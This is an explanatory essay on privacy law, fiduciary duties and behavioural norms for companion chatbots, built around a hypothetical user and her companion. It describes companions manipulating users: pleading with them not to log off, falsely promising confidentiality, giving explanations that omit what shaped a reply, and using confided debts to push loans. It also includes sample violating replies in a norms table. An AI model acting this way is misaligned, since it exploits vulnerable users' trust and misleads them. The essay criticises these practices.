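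European consumer law prohibits unfair practices that distort consumers' buying decisions, and it doesn't require proof of significant harm. It may therefore be more useful against a companion that pressures people to subscribe. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required companies selling AI subscriptions to disclose whether they can reduce or remove features. A Replika user there would at least learn before paying that the operator could change the companion.

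### Federal action in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In 2023, it required the online counseling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' mental health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. A companion AI operator that broke the same promise about users' chats could face a similar case. The law protects users much less when the privacy policy discloses the sharing in a paragraph that few people read.

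In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's operator, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The inquiry focused on children, but it also covered how the companies make money from engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Users can't see these practices themselves. Such an inquiry can compel answers and lead to a public report, but it doesn't by itself require a company to change anything. According to Mills, three organizations also filed a complaint with the FTC in January 2025, accusing Luka, the company behind Replika, of deceptive marketing and manipulative upselling.

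A month after the FTC began its inquiry, senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human. Most of the state laws also focus on children and disclosure.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal law that would override many of them, though not those protecting children. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so operators still have to follow these laws unless a court blocks or Congress overrides them. The federal law the order called for could leave Adam's Law in place while removing some of the few protections adults have.

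### China's approach

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI interaction services in December 2025. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They couldn't design their services to replace users' social lives or make users addicted. If a user threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation.

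The draft would also require providers to get separate consent before training models on people's conversations or sensitive personal data, and to let users delete their chat records. In the United States, by contrast, the major operators train on consumers' chats by default. The final rules may differ from the draft in their details.

Another part of the draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they have become, and to step in if they find signs of addiction. This could help someone whose habit is getting worse. But it would also require every provider to monitor its users' states of mind, and an operator could use a dependence score to work out how much it could charge a user before they left.

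### Consent given before anyone knows the risk

Teo and colleagues argue that the law usually protects people whose vulnerability it can identify in advance, such as children or members of particular groups. They use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop through a relationship with a chatbot. When Denise accepted the privacy policy, a week after her husband moved out, she had no attachment to Sam and hadn't yet told Sam about the wine or the debt. Nothing about her would have triggered special protection at that point.

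On this view, her consent in January can't justify what the operator does in the fall, because she couldn't have foreseen what she would confide or how hard it would become to leave. The emotional bond can also affect any later consent, since she might agree to a new use of her data if Sam asked kindly.

Defenders of consent can reply that the GDPR already covers part of this problem. Consent has to be specific and informed, so agreeing once shouldn't cover every later use, and people can withdraw consent at any time. The Replika fine suggests that the problem is at least partly poor compliance. Many adults also get comfort from companions, and a law that treated every attached user as incapable of choosing would be insulting to them.

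Withdrawing consent doesn't help much, though, if Denise thinks she might lose Sam by refusing. Asking her again before each sensitive use would be better than asking once, but people soon learn to tap through repeated requests. Identifying users as they become vulnerable would require the monitoring in China's draft. Limits that apply regardless of consent, like Utah's advertising rules, avoid both problems because the operator doesn't have to keep asking or know who is vulnerable. Such limits would prevent Denise from agreeing to a use she wanted, but few people would want their confessions matched to advertisements.

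### Rules about collection and rules about inference

Data protection law has traditionally focused on what a company collects, whether the person consented and who else receives the data. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that this is no longer enough, because a system can use someone's tone, hesitation and recurring themes to infer loneliness or depression that they never mentioned. Chesterman calls for "inference protection", in which regulators also ask whether a company drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed to, and whether it used them to shape the person's behavior.

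Existing law covers some of what companies infer about people. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a person's sexual orientation, gets the same protection as data that reveals it directly. California's attorney general concluded the same year that people's right to see their data includes the inferences a company has made about them. Washington's health privacy law explicitly covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm.

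So Denise may well have a legal right to see a depression score. But she has to know enough to ask for it, and a copy of her data can't include an inference that the system used in a reply but never stored. Teo and colleagues similarly note that people can't tell when a system is inferring their emotions or whether the inference is right.

A rule against sensitive inferences would also go too far. Sam can't respond kindly to a bad night without inferring Denise's mood, and the self-harm laws in New York, California and Connecticut depend on systems recognizing when someone is at risk. Chesterman isn't proposing a ban, and the most promising part of his idea is the question of how companies use inferences. A law could let Sam's operator use a guess about Denise's mood to decide how gently to reply or whether to show a crisis number, but forbid it from using the same guess to set her price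 or time an offer.

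## Should companies that hold confidences owe fiduciary duties?

A law that lists forbidden uses of people's secrets can only cover the uses its drafters thought of. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, for example, restricts advertising but not training. Another option is to make the operator a fiduciary, a party legally bound to act in the interest of someone who depends on and trusts it. Denise's lawyer is already her fiduciary. If her husband secretly paid the lawyer to recommend a bad settlement, she could sue without a statute that specifically addresses secret payments in custody cases.

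### Why the law binds doctors, lawyers and trustees

Denise hired a lawyer because he knows custody law and she doesn't, which also means she can't easily tell whether he is doing a good job. No contract could specify in advance what he should ask at the hearing, so he has to use his own judgment. With the hearing approaching, she can't do without him. Patients and people whose money a trustee manages also depend on someone who has a lot of discretion and whose work they can't easily check.

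The law imposes three main duties on fiduciaries. The duty of loyalty forbids a fiduciary from profiting at the expense of the person it serves. It also covers conflicts between clients, so Denise's lawyer can't represent her husband too. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention. The duty of confidentiality forbids the fiduciary from revealing or exploiting what a client confides.

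Fiduciary law also makes misconduct easier to prove. A court can make a trustee hand over a secret profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing, and a fiduciary with a conflict of interest often has to show that the deal was fair. Both rules would help people who use companion AI, because the operator has most of the evidence. Denise could hardly prove that one of Sam's replies cost her money, but the operator can look up how much that reply earned.

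### Extending the duties to online services

In 2001, the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr suggested that some online services already had a fiduciary relationship with their users. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar who made a similar argument in 2004, recounts this history on his company's site, TeachPrivacy. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School later popularized the idea under the name "information fiduciary". According to *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020), Balkin defines an information fiduciary as a person or business that has taken on special duties about the information it gets through a relationship.

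*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) argues that many online services should count as fiduciaries, as doctors and lawyers do, though perhaps with narrower duties than a doctor's. The law gives doctors and lawyers special duties because they encourage clients to trust them and clients can't monitor them. Online services also encourage trust while keeping their operations secret, and users can't tell how a company will use their information later.

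The analogy can also help defend privacy laws against constitutional challenges. American companies can argue that these laws violate their right to free speech, but few people think this right lets a doctor publish patients' secrets. If an operator has a similar relationship with its users, governments have more room to regulate what it does with their secrets.

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes a duty that would apply when a company invites trust, people respond by making themselves vulnerable, and the company controls both their data and what they see online. Companion apps meet these conditions about as clearly as any product does. A company bound by the duty couldn't process data or design its product in ways that conflict with users' best interests, and its terms of service couldn't waive the duty.

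Acting in someone's best interests can mean overruling them. A lawyer generally follows a client's wishes even when the client is making a mistake, but a teenager's trustee can refuse to buy a sports car and spend the money on education instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the trustee's kind of loyalty because companies can so easily manufacture consent. To keep the duty from extending to every part of people's lives, they limit it to what users have exposed to the company. A dating app would have to look after its users' interests in dating, but not their dental hygiene.

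This limit narrows the duty much less for a companion AI. Denise has told Sam about her drinking, her debts and her marriage, so a duty of loyalty that extends to everything she has exposed would cover most of her life. But the core of Richards and Hartzog's duty is a prohibition, so the operator wouldn't have to fix her finances. It could comply by not using what it knows about her debts, and would need to work out what is good for her only if it wanted to use that information.

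### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they agreed that the big platforms needed regulation but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right kind. Their main example was Facebook.

Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. In a post introducing their essay, Khan and Pozen pointed out that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, especially when only advertisers pay. Unless legislators said clearly that users come first, Khan and Pozen expected companies to narrow their duties to users until those duties no longer threatened profits. A companion's operator could face the same conflict. If the companion's pleas for users to stay bring in 5% of the operator's revenue, directors who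 remove them are giving up shareholders' money.

Tuch (2021) replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that this objection misreads corporate law. Delaware, where most of these companies are incorporated, requires directors to seek profit within the law. A director who knowingly lets the company break a legal duty acts in bad faith and can be personally liable, even if the violation was profitable. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would therefore have to obey it, just as they must obey minimum wage law. Financial companies already operate under duties to both customers and shareholders. BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion at the end of 2020, often as a fiduciary for its customers, while its directors owed duties to shareholders.

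Tuch seems to be right about the law, but his argument works best when directors know what the duty requires. A director who picks a convenient reading of "best interests" may avoid the legal trouble that would follow from approving a practice the law clearly forbids.

Vagueness is a serious problem for the theory of information fiduciaries. Khan and Pozen saw unresolved ambiguities in it, and Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, called its supporters "a bit fuzzy" about how companies would reconcile their duties. Richards and Hartzog answer that negligence law is vague too, yet courts have turned it into workable rules and applied it to technologies nobody had foreseen. A vague standard also makes companies more cautious, because they don't know exactly how far they can go.

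*The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) adds more specific rules for collecting data, personalizing, influencing people, giving others access and mediating between users. These rules are a better answer than the comparison with negligence, because courts took generations to work out the law of negligence, while companion apps can change every few weeks.

Khan and Pozen worried most that the duty would leave the business model intact. In their view, much of the harm comes from surveillance advertising combined with market dominance. A company could give up a few scandalous practices, call itself trustworthy and keep collecting data, while legislators lost interest in stronger measures such as breaking it up. In his 2019 post *Balkanization on Balkinization*, Pozen mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg had "sounded supportive notes" about Balkin's idea. Zuckerberg may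 have been comfortable with the duty because he didn't expect it to hurt Facebook's business much.

Richards and Hartzog reply that governments can both impose a duty of loyalty and break up companies, since a loyal company might still need breaking up and a small one can be disloyal. They also say their proposed duty would end targeted advertising in its current form. Tuch adds that if a strict duty would force fundamental changes on these companies, Khan and Pozen have a reason to support it.

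The two sides are partly talking about different duties. A weak duty would probably leave the business much as it is, as Khan and Pozen feared, while the duty Richards and Hartzog describe would cost companies a lot of money. Companies will presumably lobby for the weak one, so how the bills define the duty matters more than whether they contain the word "loyalty".

### Do companions fit better than social networks?

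Khan and Pozen gave several reasons why Facebook is unlike a doctor, and some of them don't apply to companions. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook could connect people without tracking them across the web. Sam needs personal information too, since it can't comfort Denise about the hearing unless she mentions it. Facebook also provides a network instead of personal judgment, whereas Sam replies to Denise individually. And while advertisers pay Facebook, many companion apps charge their users.

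Companion operators still differ from doctors in other ways. Khan and Pozen noted that patients understand and approve the main terms of their treatment, while over two-thirds of Facebook users didn't know that the company classified their interests. Companion users are little better informed about what the operator stores. Subscriptions don't remove the conflict of interest either, because an operator can charge more or offer less once a user is too attached to leave.

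Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the original proposal failed because platforms lacked three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and users' vulnerability that comes from trust. Marks says AI systems sold as advisers, therapists, agents and companions cultivate all three.

This seems right about trust but less so about delegation. An AI agent that files someone's taxes is acting on that person's behalf. Denise has asked Sam to listen, and courts don't usually treat an ordinary friend as a fiduciary just for listening. But she has delegated the handling of her secrets to the operator, which supports duties of loyalty and confidentiality better than a general duty to look after her.

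Marks would treat chatbots differently depending on where they fall on a spectrum, from systems that companies market as doing a fiduciary's job to systems whose users imagine an authority the systems never claimed. A court would place a product by looking at its marketing and design, how it presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. A bot on Character.AI that claims to be a licensed therapist is near the first end. ChatGPT is probably nearer the second when someone asks it for workout advice and ends up treating it as a husband. Sam is somewhere in between, since its operator invites Denise to confide but promises only a friend.

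Under Marks's proposal, a chatbot's words can create duties for the company that deploys it. If a character posing as a therapist says that everything stays "just between you and me", a court could hold the operator to that promise, even if its privacy policy contradicts it. Marks would not let companies disclaim these duties in standard terms of service. This is one of the most useful parts of his proposal, because users read the chatbot's promise when deciding whether to confide.

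Marks also thinks that courts can start now, using the same methods they have long used to recognize new fiduciary relationships. In 2019, however, the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* observed that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, and treated Balkin's idea mainly as a model for legislation. A first case about a fake therapist might succeed, but a suit by a user of an ordinary companion app would be much riskier.

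Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty on how the chatbot is designed. A company that makes a chatbot seem attentive, understanding and competent to advise should meet a matching standard of care. An operator funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that when someone asked about business loans. It could still pursue engagement, but not at the expense of the user's well-being. Erickson answers the objection that nobody owes loyalty to the owner of a hammer by placing the duty on the companies that make and deploy the chatbot.

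Erickson also considers whether a loyal chatbot would nag its users. If someone asks for the best vape, it could explain the risks and still answer. He would have it refuse only egregious requests, judged by how severe and likely the harm is and whether it would fall on anyone else. He acknowledges that this leaves a lot of judgment to operators.

His reliance on disclosure is less convincing. Forkast, a trade news site, reports a growing view that disclosure isn't enough when users can't see how a conflict affects an AI agent. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, warnings and labels barely changed how many people chose sponsored books. A doctor who discloses a payment from a drug company still has to recommend suitable treatment, and an operator that discloses a conflict should still have to recommend what suits the user.

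Fiduciary duties fit most naturally when people use chatbots for health advice. After OpenAI and Anthropic launched features that analyze medical records, the law professor Nita Farahany wrote, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." She argued that people are shifting their trust from accountable institutions to systems that refuse accountability. Solove agrees and thinks it is long past time to make technology companies information fiduciaries, especially in healthcare and therapy.

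A court could compare a chatbot's medical advice with what a competent doctor would have said. It has no such standard for a friend, and experts might disagree about whether a companion should have told a user to go to bed or asked about her marriage. A duty of care would therefore be hard to apply to much of what companions do. A duty of loyalty depends on whose interests the operator was serving, which a court can often determine from the operator's internal tests and emails.

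### Loyalty bills and India's data fiduciaries

American legislators have proposed very different versions of the duty. The federal Data Care Act of 2019 would have barred companies from using people's data to benefit themselves at those people's expense, but only if this foreseeably caused material physical or financial harm or was "unexpected and highly offensive". New York's privacy bill of the same year went much further and would have required companies to act in consumers' best interests without regard to their own. Neither became law. Khan and Pozen's criticism applies much better to the federal bill, which companies could have satisfied by avoiding the worst abuses.

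The boldest proposals for chatbots come from North Carolina. Senator Burgin introduced SB 624, which would create a duty of loyalty, in March 2025 (UNC School of Government, *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*, 2025). The bill was still in committee a year later, according to the Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). In June 2026, Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* listed nearly 90 state bills and put only SB 624 in its "Duty of Loyalty" category. An amendment to House Bill 301 (2026) would have created a similar duty, but legislators tabled it.

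Burgin introduced another bill, SB 963, in May 2026. The bill, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026), would bar operators from designing chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. Four of its more specific duties, which cover collecting data, personalizing, influencing users and giving others access, closely match the contexts that Hartzog and Richards proposed. Operators of companions would also have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and put users' psychological well-being ahead of keeping them engaged.

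SB 963 has problems, though. It would require operators to remove anything that links a conversation to a particular user before storing it. Read literally, this would stop Sam from remembering Denise at all. The bill also requires a new consent process at the start of every interaction, in which the operator explains that the chatbot can't experience "love or lust". And to prevent dependence, operators would have to monitor users for it, which carries the same risk of misuse as monitoring under China's draft rules.

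India's national privacy law uses the word "fiduciary" so broadly that its use there is less significant than it may seem. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 calls any organization that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and the person the data is about a "data principal". The first term covers roughly the same organizations that European law calls controllers, so a shop with a digital customer list can be a data fiduciary.

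The Indian act's requirements include consent or another permitted basis for processing data, reasonable security, and notice of data breaches. It also bars advertising targeted at children and processing likely to harm their well-being. But it has no general rule that a company must put adults' interests ahead of its own, so calling companies "data fiduciaries" would give Denise no extra rights there. The act also gives duties to the people whose data is processed, such as not filing frivolous complaints, and lets the authorities fine them up to 10,000 rupees for violations.

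### Confidentiality and privilege

Making Sam's operator a fiduciary wouldn't keep Denise's chats out of court. A duty of confidentiality stops someone from volunteering a secret, but only a legal privilege lets someone withhold it from a court. Many fiduciaries owe confidentiality without having a privilege. Doctors, for instance, must keep patients' secrets, but US federal courts recognize no general doctor-patient privilege outside psychotherapy.

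Some proposals blur the difference between a privilege and a duty of confidentiality. Erickson calls information given to a fiduciary "privileged" but would let a chatbot's operator disclose it in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations, which makes it a duty of confidentiality with an exception. Balkin instead proposes that the government should need a warrant to get at least some of what people share with information fiduciaries. Under the American third-party doctrine, people can lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, but Balkin argues that they should keep it when the company owes them a duty of trust. This would restrict the police but wouldn't stop Denise's husband's lawyer from requesting her chats.

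In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for conversations with AI to be protected like conversations with a therapist. The Supreme Court accepted the argument that psychotherapy patients need a privilege to speak frankly, and the same argument supports a privilege for AI conversations. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may need to speak frankly at least as much as a therapist's patient does. It also seems unfair to protect only people who can afford a therapist.

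A privilege also has a cost, since it keeps relevant evidence from judges and juries. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore suggested that a privilege is justified only if:

1. people communicate in the belief that what they say will stay confidential
2. confidentiality is essential to the relationship
3. the community wants to encourage the relationship
4. disclosure would do more harm to the relationship than good to the case

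Companion AI has trouble with all four. Many users doubt that their chats are private, and they confide anyway. DuckDuckGo's survey found that most people don't know courts can subpoena chats, so that threat can't be deterring many of them. It could deter more people as they hear about actual subpoenas, and that would strengthen the argument for a privilege. Legislators also disagree about whether to encourage these relationships. And in Denise's case, a judge deciding where a child should live has a strong reason to ask about her drinking.

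Unlike a chatbot, a therapist has a license to lose and, in many places, a duty to act if a patient threatens someone. A legal privilege covering every chat with a general assistant would protect people planning a fraud as well as people describing a divorce, unless it had exceptions. OpenAI has an interest in such a privilege, which might have helped it resist the newspapers' demand for users' chats.

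A narrower privilege would answer some of these objections. It could cover only conversations in which someone was seeking emotional support, belong to the user instead of the operator, and let a judge read disputed passages in private. If a user has died, the family could waive it to sue the operator. The privilege is easiest to justify for people who aren't parties to a lawsuit, like the users whose chats the newspapers wanted. They gain nothing from the suit, and the court usually has other ways to get the evidence. It is harder to justify a privilege that would let Denise hide her drinking from the judge.

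### A loan advert

Suppose Sam's operator uses Denise's $19,000 credit card debt to choose an advert. In *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (Harvard Business Review, 2018), Jonathan Zittrain, who developed the fiduciary proposal with Balkin, argued that a fiduciary could still show dog food adverts to dog owners but couldn't promote payday loans to people it knew were emotionally and financially vulnerable.

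A payday lender might charge $15 to borrow $100 for two weeks, or about 390% a year. If the operator showed Denise that offer at 11:40 on a bad night because people in distress are more likely to accept, it would be exploiting her confidences to profit from a loan that would probably hurt her. Every serious version of the duty would forbid this. Even the Data Care Act would probably cover it, because the financial harm is easy to foresee.

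Other loans could help her. If her cards charge 24%, she is paying about $4,560 a year in interest, and a loan at 12% would halve that. Suppose the lender offering 12% pays the operator nothing, while another lender charges 20% and pays the operator $400 for each new borrower. If the operator shows her only the second offer, she still saves money over her cards, but she pays about $1,520 more in the first year than with the 12% loan, and she never learns that the cheaper loan existed. A duty of loyalty should also forbid showing her only that offer, since the operator did it for the $400.

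The duty is less clear when the operator shows Denise the best loan available and earns a commission on it. Strict trust law would generally forbid the commission unless she gave informed consent, even if the loan was good for her. The Data Care Act would allow it, because she suffers no detriment. Richards and Hartzog would permit targeted ads that really serve users' interests and wishes, which might include this one. But Denise told Sam about the debt because nobody else knew, and she may not want a lender to guess it from her click. A sensible rule would let her ask for loan offers but bar the operator from raising them based on what she confides.

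### A plea not to log off

Denise says goodnight, and Sam, her companion AI, begs her to stay. De Freitas and colleagues found that replies like this kept people chatting longer, though not because they were enjoying themselves. Denise wants to leave, and sleep is probably good for her, but the operator gains if she stays. Loyalty to her wishes and loyalty to her best interests would both mean letting her go. Marks argues that loyalty should forbid exploiting emotional reliance, and SB 963 would put her well-being ahead of engagement.

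The Data Care Act probably wouldn't cover a companion's plea to stay when someone says goodbye. Its duty of loyalty governs how companies use people's identifying data, and a companion can make that plea without using any. Such farewell tactics worked even on people who had only just met the companion. A law that regulates only data would therefore allow one of the clearest cases of disloyalty, which is a good reason to regulate design as well, as Richards and Hartzog propose.

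An operator shouldn't be able to avoid the duty by failing to check whether its model pleads with users to stay. Even if it never told the model to plead, it can test for such replies and is the one that profits from them. Once it knows that the pleas keep people online and decides to leave them in, it can no longer excuse itself by saying that it didn't ask for them.

Context can still change the answer. If Denise's goodnight suggested that she meant to harm herself, a loyal companion would keep her talking and help her reach a crisis line. A user who asked for a melodramatic vampire might also want him to object when she leaves. An operator could allow that while ensuring he gives in after one line.

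### A transfer to a buyer

Selling a database of confessions to a company that wants only the data would be a plain breach of confidentiality and loyalty. Selling the whole service, as with Character.AI, is a harder case, because many users want their companion to survive. The duty limits the terms of such a sale considerably, though it doesn't determine whether the company should sell.

The American Bar Association's model rule already lets lawyers sell a practice, but each client must get written notice, and clients who don't object within 90 days are presumed to consent to the transfer of their files. Clients can take their files elsewhere, and the buyer can't raise their fees because of the sale. Character.AI's users had two days to object.

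Richards and Hartzog propose chain-link contracts, which would require anyone who receives personal information to accept the original company's duties and impose them on the next recipient. If Sam's operator were sold, the buyer would owe Denise the same duty of loyalty and couldn't pass her chats to a data broker that refused to accept that duty. The opening contract for Character.AI did roughly the opposite.

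Companies that buy chats could also be liable for helping a fiduciary break its duty. In a 1965 case that Solove describes, a court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidentiality. If operators were fiduciaries, a company that knowingly bought chats on terms disloyal to users might face a similar claim, so buyers would have their own reason to insist on loyal terms.

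The duty gives less guidance about people who stopped using the app years ago and won't read a notice. Treating their silence as consent would be risky, because they gain nothing from the transfer.

Bankruptcy makes fiduciary duties harder to enforce, because a failed company also has to repay its creditors, and a buyer that must be loyal to users may bid less. A judge might decide that creditors shouldn't bear that loss. But when a trustee goes bankrupt, its creditors can't take the money it was holding for other people. If the law treated confidences the same way, creditors could sell the app, but its new operator would still owe Denise loyalty.

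## How should a companion AI behave with what it knows?

A duty of loyalty would help a court assess Sam's operator after something has gone wrong. Sam's developers need more specific guidance, because the system has to reply within seconds of Denise saying goodnight. A good norm would let two strangers read that reply and usually agree on whether it complied.

### Six norms

The table applies six norms to things Denise might say to Sam.

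| Norm | Denise's message | Complies | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth about who can read the chat | Asks if this stays between them | "I can't promise that. The company stores our chats, its staff can read some of them, and a court could demand them." | "Always. Your secrets are safe with me." |
| Don't ask for facts the task doesn't need | Wants help with a text to her sister | "What would you like her to know?" | "Sure. How much do you owe altogether?" |
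| Use a memory only where she would welcome it | Wants to celebrate a good review at work | "Congratulations! Dinner out, or a film at home?" | "Congratulations! Will you manage it without drinking?" |
| Show inferences on request | Asks what Sam has worked out about her | "From your late messages, I've guessed that you may be depressed. You can correct or delete that." | "I only know what you've told me." |
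| Never use a confided weakness to sell or prolong use | Says goodnight | "Goodnight. I hope you sleep well." | "You'll only lie there worrying about the hearing. Stay a bit?" |
| Let her leave and delete | Wants to close her account | "You can do that in Settings. Backups last another 30 days." | "After all we've been through? Tell me why first." |

The compliant replies are right only if they are true of Sam's operator. A language model has no information about who can read a chat unless the operator puts it in the prompt. Without it, the model may falsely promise confidentiality, as Character.AI's bots did. OpenAI addresses part of this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the version of October 29, 2026, a model shouldn't claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs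 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Christakis would also have operators state on the chat screen that people may review chats and how long the company keeps the reviewed ones, so that Denise would find out without having to ask.

The norm against unnecessary questions resembles data minimization, a GDPR principle that limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose. The principle is harder to apply when Denise just wants company, because almost any question about her life could serve that purpose. One test is whether Sam's reply would depend on her answer. "How did the hearing go?" passes, because good and bad news call for different replies. "What's your card balance?" fails if Sam would comfort her the same way whether she owed $9,000 or $19,000.

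Chesterman's proposal for inference protection and the GDPR's right of access both support showing people what a system has inferred. The Model Spec also tells models to distinguish what a user said from what the model concluded, and to answer questions about their use of context fully and accurately. KIberblick suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalized a reply. But the explanation may be wrong, since researchers have repeatedly found that models' explanations leave out information that affected their answers. A list of the inferences stored in the operator's records would be better evidence.

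Marks's fiduciary proposal and North Carolina's SB 963 would both forbid operators from exploiting people's emotional reliance. *INTIMA*, a benchmark for companion behavior (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026), includes a label for replies that keep a user engaged beyond their informational needs. That definition is too broad for Sam, because Denise rarely needs information at 11:40. The norm in the table forbids only keeping her in the conversation by using what she has confided. A companion that hints it has one more thing to say uses nothing she has confided, so it would instead break the norm about letting her leave.

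European law already gives people the right to have their personal data deleted. It is easy to check whether a company has replied to a deletion request, but not whether it has deleted the data, as the tests of deleted memories showed.

### When to bring up a memory

It is hard to tell when someone would want a companion AI to bring up something it remembers. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters about this. Their main findings come from the eight users they asked about specific times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or raised something.

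The users liked it when a companion used its memory to continue something they had shared. One praised a companion for asking whether the last batch of jasmine had dried yet. Another liked it when a character silently put the user's hand in his pocket, a gesture from an earlier scene. But accurate memories could be unwelcome. One companion asked "are you okay?" while its user was happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood. Another warned a user off cold drinks just after the user had asked for something iced. Users also complained when companions remembered too little, including one who had to supply the same materials again and again.

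Guo and colleagues conclude that permission to keep information, permission to use it in a particular reply, and permission to mention it are all different. Denise might want Sam to remember her drinking so that it doesn't suggest a wine bar, but not to bring it up on her birthday. If she tells Sam to drop the subject, it shouldn't take that as permission to keep using the information silently. Most memory pages only let her keep or delete a fact, so she can't express these preferences there.

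The researchers turned the interviews into a set of instructions called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model should check:

1. whether it concerns the right person and is still true
2. whether the user permits this use
3. whether the reply would be worse without it
4. whether there is a reason to use it now
5. whether the reply assumes more than the memory supports

Passing one check doesn't make up for a memory's failure on another. The model then ignores the memory, lets it shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks first. If the model asks, the question has to be easy to decline and mustn't reveal the memory. If Sam asked, "Should I take your drinking into account?", it would already have brought up the drinking.

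To test Reconsider, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios and gave them to five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Each model answered every scenario twice, once with Reconsider and once with brief instructions to answer the message and not invent any history. Two other models judged the 400 pairs of replies without knowing which reply in each pair used Reconsider.

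| Judge | Preferred Reconsider | Preferred brief instructions | Couldn't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Pro | 36.5% | 21.3% | 42.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.8% | 28.0% | 21.3% |

In one scenario, a user wanted to celebrate an exam that had gone well. With the brief instructions, DeepSeek's model brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing again by suggesting they put them aside. With Reconsider, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. But Reconsider could also make a model too cautious. Another user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the stored history contained two likely causes, a late team project and a lease renewal. Grok named both with the brief instructions, but with Reconsider it said it couldn't guess and mentioned neither.

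These results are weak evidence that users would prefer Reconsider. No people rated the replies, and the scenarios came from the same interviews as the instructions. The judges often disagreed, and each gave relatively high scores to models from its own maker. The improvement was clear for DeepSeek and Gemini but not for GPT or Claude.

Much of the improvement may also have come from the general advice about conversation that Reconsider includes alongside its memory rules. The researchers removed the memory rules, kept the general advice, and ran DeepSeek and Claude again. The full version beat this one by only 6 and 8 percentage points, depending on the judge, whereas it had beaten the brief instructions by 22 and 20 points for the same two models. So the case for distinguishing between keeping a memory and using it rests mainly on the interviews and on how familiar the problem is from ordinary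 friendships.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's latest Model Spec contains rules much like these. A model shouldn't use or mention context "merely because it is available", and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. It should ask or state its assumption when something is unclear or sensitive. The Spec also adopts contextual integrity. In one example, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

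Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example has this weakness, since hardly anyone would defend telling a user's colleagues that she is pregnant. It would be more useful to know whether the model should mention her pregnancy when she asks for a good sushi restaurant.

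Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. The constitution treats privacy mainly as one of many values Claude should weigh, and gives much less guidance than the Spec on when to bring up something personal, so it is easier to tell whether an OpenAI model has broken its published rules on memory. Good judgment may work better in situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but only if training reliably produces it.

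The two companies are closer on emotional reliance. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which told models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI introduced this as a root-level rule, so neither users nor app developers can override it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company also trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy attachment. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is.

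Both also reject manipulation. OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves such commitments unchanged. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Anthropic's constitution rules out influencing people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. It suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This is a good test for a companion, because users can't see most of the ways a reply might influence them. Sam, for example, would hardly be comfortable telling Denise that it mentioned the hearing to stop her logging off.

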